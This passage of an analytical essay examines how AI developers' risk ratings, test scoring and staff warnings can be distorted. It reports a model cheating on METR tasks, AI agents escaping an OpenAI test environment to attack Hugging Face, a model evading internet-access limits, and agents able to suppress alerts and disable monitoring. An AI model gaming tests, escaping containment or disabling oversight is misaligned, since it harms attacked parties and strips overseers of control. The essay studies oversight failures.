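The ratings "very low" and "low" have no published numerical meaning, so nobody can compare them with outcomes. It can also be unclear whether a rating has risen. In February, Anthropic called the risk for automated research "low for the time being" in one passage and "very low" in its summary table. ai.rud.is says that the rating stayed at "low" in August, but compared with the February table, it rose.

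Anthropic did give numbers for one danger, the use of a new biological weapon far worse than COVID-19. According to thezvi, the estimates it drew on ranged from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 50 per decade, and it called biological risk "low" overall. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. The reassuring category is very broad, as the theory of cheap talk predicts for a reporter who prefers good news. But honest experts who can't narrow the range would also choose a broad category, and these experts had few past events to learn from.

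A leader should ask for a numerical range as well as the word used to describe the risk. If a team gives her a range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, she can at least ask which assumptions produce the higher figure.

### One model, several scores

Test scores also depend on judgement, though they look more objective than an employee's opinion. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model sometimes cheated, and the estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

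A model's success rate depends on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts. It passes 50 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the tester discards the 20 cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

A time horizon exaggerates such differences. Suppose the success rate falls by five percentage points each time the task length doubles. A choice that adds 20 points at every length then moves the 50% mark by four doublings, making the horizon 16 times as long. METR also considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, so the two higher figures for GPT-5.6 Sol mainly show that the model was too capable for the test to measure accurately.

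The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the leader wants to know. If she wants to know whether the model can do a programmer's job, cheating should count as failure. If she is worried that it will find ways around its restrictions, successful cheating is part of the danger. A team could honestly use either rule, but it would be distorting the result if it believed one rule answered her question and used the other because the figure looked better.

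The set-up around a model can matter as much as how the test is scored. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with the software that the test's organisers use for every model, but 95% with software its developer designed to help it keep track of what it has already tried.

The 60% figure is fairer for comparing models, since the organisers test each one in the same way. The 95% figure is arguably more useful for estimating risk, because a determined user will give the model all the help available. A developer could quote the higher figure to customers and the lower one in a risk report, and both statements would be true. A leader could discover this only by seeing both statements.

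The choice of questions also affects a score. Anthropic's August report used a test called CoBench, in which models try to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. thezvi reports that an unreleased internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%, well below the 85% that Anthropic thought would indicate a full substitute for its researchers. But Anthropic had left out the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. If these were 400 out of 1,000 problems, and Model 2 could solve them too, it would score about 78% on the full set. Removing easy questions sensibly keeps a test informative, and 85% may be the right threshold for the harder set. A leader should check that the team chose the questions and the threshold before it saw the model's score.

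### Tests a developer could run on itself

Sealed forecasts would be the easiest improvement. Before testing a model, each evaluator would write down the score they expect, how it will be calculated and what the company should do if the score passes a given threshold. If the method later changed, the record would show whether it changed before or after the result. In February, Anthropic had a threshold of 0.6 but had not publicly committed to any response if a model exceeded it. With a written commitment, outsiders could have seen whether the company kept to it.

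Forecasts would also show, over several releases, which evaluators tend to forecast too low. Suppose 16 people each forecast the scores of eight models in a year, making 128 forecasts. If their errors are as correlated as those of the ten engineers in the previous section, the 128 forecasts provide only about as much information as 15 independent ones. That is enough to notice a large and consistent error, but not to measure a small one.

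A developer can report its results under every reasonable scoring rule and mark the one it chose in advance as the main one. This takes little extra work once the tests have run. If a model stays below the threshold under all the rules, the choice of rule can't have affected the decision. If it crosses the threshold under some of them, the developer has to explain which rule best reflects the danger.

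It is harder to test whether scores bunch just below thresholds, because developers publish so few scores near them. Anthropic's February report contains two examples. People using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well at planning how to acquire biological weapons as people with only the internet, slightly below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for stricter safeguards. Anthropic applied those safeguards anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. Opus 4.6 scored slightly above the 0.6 threshold for research ability, but Anthropic used other evidence to rule the ability out. Anthropic went against the test result in both cases, towards caution in the first and away from it in the second.

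A leader can't identify a pattern from two scores. Suppose honest scores near a threshold fall equally often on each side, and a developer quietly moves half of the unfavourable ones across, so that three-quarters end up on the favourable side. The leader would have about a nine in ten chance of detecting this with 30 such scores, but would usually miss it with ten. The thresholds would also need to stay the same, and developers often revise theirs.

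Anthropic could test the staff survey by randomly giving half of its employees a neutral questionnaire and the other half one that names the safeguards at stake. Any difference beyond chance would show how much the wording changed their answers. But if 30% gave a high answer to the neutral version and 10% to the other, the company would need about 60 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so sixteen are far too few. For the follow-ups, it could pick people at random from everyone who answered and have someone outside the team ask the questions.

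The February report also can't show whether incentives lowered employees' estimates. By then Anthropic had adopted a policy with softer commitments at the research threshold, so employees had less reason to deny that a model had reached it. If fear of the safeguards had kept their estimates down, the estimates should then have risen. They did rise, but the models had also become much more capable, which could also explain the increase.

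Outside replication avoids some of these problems, since an organisation like METR can run its own tasks and score them by its own rules. But METR also ran short of difficult tasks, and it depends on developers for access. When it reviewed the staff survey, it had to rely on Anthropic's summary of what five employees said when questioned again. The best way to replicate that survey would be for METR to question the 16 employees itself, in confidence, and publish their answers without needing Anthropic's permission.

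## Employee warnings at AI developers and the records they leave

When employees warn their leaders about a danger and the leaders do nothing, the employees have reported honestly and the leaders are at fault. But mishandling an accurate warning can distort later ones, because colleagues notice what the warning achieved and how it hurt the people who gave it, and some of them will soften or withhold their own.

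If leaders ignore warnings, employees learn that speaking up is useless, but they may still answer honestly when asked. They may be too afraid to do so if leaders punish warnings.

Either lesson makes silence less reassuring. Suppose five engineers notice a serious fault in a test, and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it. All five will stay silent only about 3% of the time. If nobody raises false alarms and the leader initially put the chance of a fault at 20%, hearing nothing should lower her estimate to less than 1%. Now suppose the company dismisses someone for raising a similar concern, and each engineer's chance of reporting the fault drops to 10%. All five will then stay silent 59% of the time, and hearing nothing should lower her estimate only to 13%. She may not realise that silence has become much weaker evidence against a fault.

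### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 September, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

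Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, told the newspaper that the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers found. He also said OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The article quotes no one denying that the executives received the emails.

The employees wrote before the attack, so hindsight can't have shaped their words, and the reporters saw the messages themselves. The emails are good evidence that the two employees believed the monitoring was too weak and that executives knew they believed it. The employees also seem to have been right. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

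The emails show much less about what the executives believed. An executive who put the chance of an escape at 0.1% could have replied that the tests had to stay on schedule. So could one who put it at 10% and wanted the release anyway, or one who never made an estimate. If the executive who estimated 10% then assured the board that the tests were safe, that would be strategic distortion. The same assurance from the one who estimated 0.1% would be a sincere mistake, perhaps one that the release date encouraged.

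The reply also differs from the orders in Vietnam because the executives insisted on a date, not a number. Nobody has reported that the executives told employees to lower an estimate. But employees who warn of a danger and get an answer about the schedule can guess which estimates their leaders would welcome.

A leader can avoid this gap by answering each warning with her own estimate. She might write, "I think there is a 2% chance that agents will escape during this test, and I accept that because they will have no passwords." Writing this takes a few minutes, and an investigator could later compare her estimate with what she told the board.

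An investigator would also want to see the other warnings that the executives received that spring. Two employees told The New York Times that staff had raised concerns for months and that executives dismissed them or acted too slowly. If most of those concerns came to nothing, overlooking two emails would be easier to understand. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to want the rest of the exchange, though not to doubt the messages its reporters saw.

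Outsiders got a similar reception, according to the same article. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths to show this. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. Its researcher Patrick Wardle said the report languished until he contacted friends at the company, which is hard to reconcile with Pusateri's claim of immediate action. Unlike employees, these researchers could complain to a newspaper without risking their jobs.

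OpenAI has also acted on warnings. On 28 September, it announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. By then, however, the attack had made ignoring a warning far riskier, so the decision provides little evidence of how executives treated warnings in the spring.

### Three dismissals

About three days after that announcement, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on the safety of its models. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports their accounts of why they lost their jobs. They gave more detail in a letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak,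 Wang and Balesni. Records inside OpenAI could test much of what they claim:

| Employee | Reason given, by the employee's account | The employee's defence | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | He tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation | Dated versions of the policies, and his messages to METR |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents | His messages to managers, and the documents before and after his changes |
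| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Her requests to IT, and the times at which she opened and reported the email |

Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual". Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. All three denied leaking a story about a new kind of model whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak and no longer knew what the rules allowed. Some colleagues probably are afraid, but those who keep in touch with dismissed friends may be more worried than the rest of the staff.

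OpenAI replied in a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express printed in full. The company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would stay "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, but published no details of the violations.

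Neither side's general claims should change an outsider's view much. A company would deny retaliation whether or not it had retaliated, and many people would call their dismissal unfair even if they had broken the rules. Wang's account of the email deserves more weight because OpenAI presumably holds login records that could disprove it, so inventing the story would have been risky. But even if she is right about that email, OpenAI could still have found a different breach.

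The timing is ambiguous too. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article, points out that OpenAI had recently promised to share information with outside evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. Koch and the two co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they have a side in the dispute. Dismissing METR's contact less than three weeks after the promise was bound to look bad, so a company looking for a pretext might have waited, although angry executives sometimes act immediately.

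### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI may have found real breaches that it would have forgiven in less outspoken employees. An investigator therefore has to find out how the company treated similar breaches by other employees.

Suppose OpenAI's files show 20 similar breaches by employees who had not raised safety concerns, and that it dismissed two of them. Adding the three outspoken employees, who were also dismissed, makes 23 breaches and five dismissals. If speaking out made no difference, the chance that the five would include all three outspoken employees is about 0.6%. However, the three dismissals may have come from a single decision. Counting them as one case gives three dismissals in 21 cases, and the chance that theirs would be among them rises to 14%. OpenAI maintains that the three employees' breaches were serious and repeated,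 so somebody who doesn't know which employees had spoken out should decide which breaches were similar.

The investigator should also find out whose accounts the company searched. Suppose one employee in ten has mishandled a sensitive document. A search of 30 outspoken employees will find about three breaches, all of them real, and none among colleagues whose accounts weren't searched. If OpenAI searched everyone with access to the leaked information, the findings would better support its version of events. The dates also matter because an investigation that began before the employees raised a particular concern can't have been a response to it.

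To test whether the dismissals frightened other staff, the company could compare the number of internal warnings before and after them. If the number fell from 30 in September to 18 in October, fear could be the reason. The fall could also be due to chance, since one that large would happen about 6% of the time if the underlying rate had not changed. Or staff might have had less to warn about, because OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in late September.

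Comparing signed with anonymous warnings would help show whether safer testing or fear caused the fall in warnings. Safer testing should make both kinds rarer. If signed warnings fell from 24 to 8 while anonymous ones rose from 6 to 10, fear would be the more likely cause.

Fear can also make warnings vaguer without making them fewer. "The monitor misses a third of these actions" might become "we may want to revisit monitoring coverage". To test for this, a reader could rate how vague each message is without seeing its date, and the ratings could then be compared over time. Later messages might be vaguer because the problems were less clear, so the reader should also check whether the writers still gave numbers when they had them.

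### Haste and distortion in safety reports

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time. In three and a half years there, he helped write the company's current policy for assessing dangerous abilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He then published an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next and failing to take the care he thought the work needed.

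Robinson objected mainly to releasing systems and then strengthening their safeguards once problems appear. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* describes one of his examples. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI improved its security, but a model in training still got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, as it should have. Robinson wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy" (quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*) so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster.

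OpenAI answered that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Both sides can cite the autumn of 2026 as evidence, because the company did pause, but only after its safeguards had failed.

According to these newspapers, Robinson's criticism concerns haste, which usually leads to honest error. They don't quote him accusing anyone of stating a lower risk in a safety report than they believed. He would be an unusually good witness on whether anyone did. An investigator could ask him what rating he would have given each model at the time, then check his answers against the drafts, because someone who has resigned in protest may remember having had more doubts than he did.

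Haste and distortion should leave different traces in the drafts. A hurried team leaves tests unfinished, copies passages from the last report and keeps its first rating because nobody had time to question it. In a distorted report, the risk rating may drop from one draft to the next without new test results, perhaps on the day a manager mentioned the launch date.

A dated log of who changed each rating, and why, would make such traces easier to find. Suppose 12 safety reports each rate four dangers, eight of the 48 ratings change between drafts, and all eight go down. If rises and falls were equally likely, that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But falls are more likely, because teams add safeguards while they are writing, which honestly lowers the risk. The log should therefore record the rating of what a model can do separately from the rating of the risk that remains after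 safeguards, since new safeguards can explain a fall only in the second rating.

### California's demand for records

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. NPR reports that the state accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

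The state claims that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. If employees recognised the signs, executives may have made safety claims that they knew were false, but if employees missed them, the company was careless and may still have been sincere. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

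California also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are incidents the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The total does not show what executives knew before July, because OpenAI found some incidents only when it reviewed its records. For each incident, an investigator needs to know when an employee first noticed it and when an executive first heard about it.

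Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that the total is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly, although the company had promised in September to err on the side of transparency about such incidents. The difference could be due to concealment or to a review that was still finding incidents.

The state complains that its subpoenas have so far produced little beyond public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Those messages show what OpenAI told other people but don't show what its staff believed. OpenAI disputes that it hides its failures. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Pusateri described OpenAI's review of the incidents as "extensive and transparent" and said the company would keep sharing information with the state. He also argued that California was singling out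 OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company has found. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

At AI developers, AI agents may also be able to interfere with records, a problem Shell and Central Command did not have. According to the Associated Press, the lawsuit cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do that, a missing alert doesn't prove that nothing happened or that a person deleted it. Automatic copies like the ones that preserved Central Command's emails will help only if the agents can't change them.

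### Which warnings the law protects

California's Senate Bill No. 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects some of the people who report such risks. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting such a risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem.

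The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's own rules. The law defines a catastrophic risk as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Its rules require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Those developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report, and inform directors and officers about the reports every quarter.

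The two employees who emailed executives chose recipients the law covers. Weak monitoring of one test might not be a danger on that scale, but if OpenAI's published framework had promised the monitoring, a warning that it was missing would qualify. The law does not list METR or newspapers as recipients, so Korbak's messages to METR and the employees' conversations with The New York Times seem to fall outside these protections, though other laws may apply.

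If an employee who raised a concern and also broke a rule sues over being dismissed, the law requires the employee to show that a protected warning probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. Proving the breach is not enough if the company would have forgiven someone else for it, so developers have a good reason to keep dated files on every breach, including the ones they forgive.

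### Outside assessors and confidentiality

An outside assessor who works inside a company can hear warnings before managers edit them. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. On 29 September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed a non-binding White House accord that includes a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. In its 9 October statement, OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details "in the coming weeks".

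The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to end its work with METR or narrow METR's access. Even with full access, assessors rely on employees to tell them where to look. An employee who believes Korbak lost his job over how he talked to METR may answer an assessor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing, so the assessor might never learn which other questions to ask.

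Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. According to KJZZ, one of the company's research leaders "strongly" agreed with their recommendations in an internal memo. Written rules would protect employees and make it easier for OpenAI to prove a real breach. The rules should let assessors speak to staff without a manager present. They should also let assessors read the original messages, since METR saw only summaries of some of the exchanges behind Anthropic's staff survey.

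OpenAI still has good reasons to keep some information secret. Details of how its agents broke into other companies could help criminals repeat the attacks, and the victims may need time to repair their systems. Leaks also discourage employees from writing frankly, which leaves the company without records an investigator needs. A complete archive is also an attractive target for hackers. A Hacktron researcher said that his team's break-in could have given him full access to OpenAI employees' messages on Slack.

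Secrecy about the dismissals is partly justified too, because an employer shouldn't publish accusations against named people whenever they complain. But OpenAI has asked the public to trust a finding that only it can check. It could choose an assessor acceptable to all three former employees and let it read the investigation files in confidence and compare their cases with earlier breaches. The assessor would publish only whether the files supported the stated reasons for the dismissals and whether OpenAI had treated other people the same way. METR would be a poor choice because its own messages with Korbak are part of the dispute.
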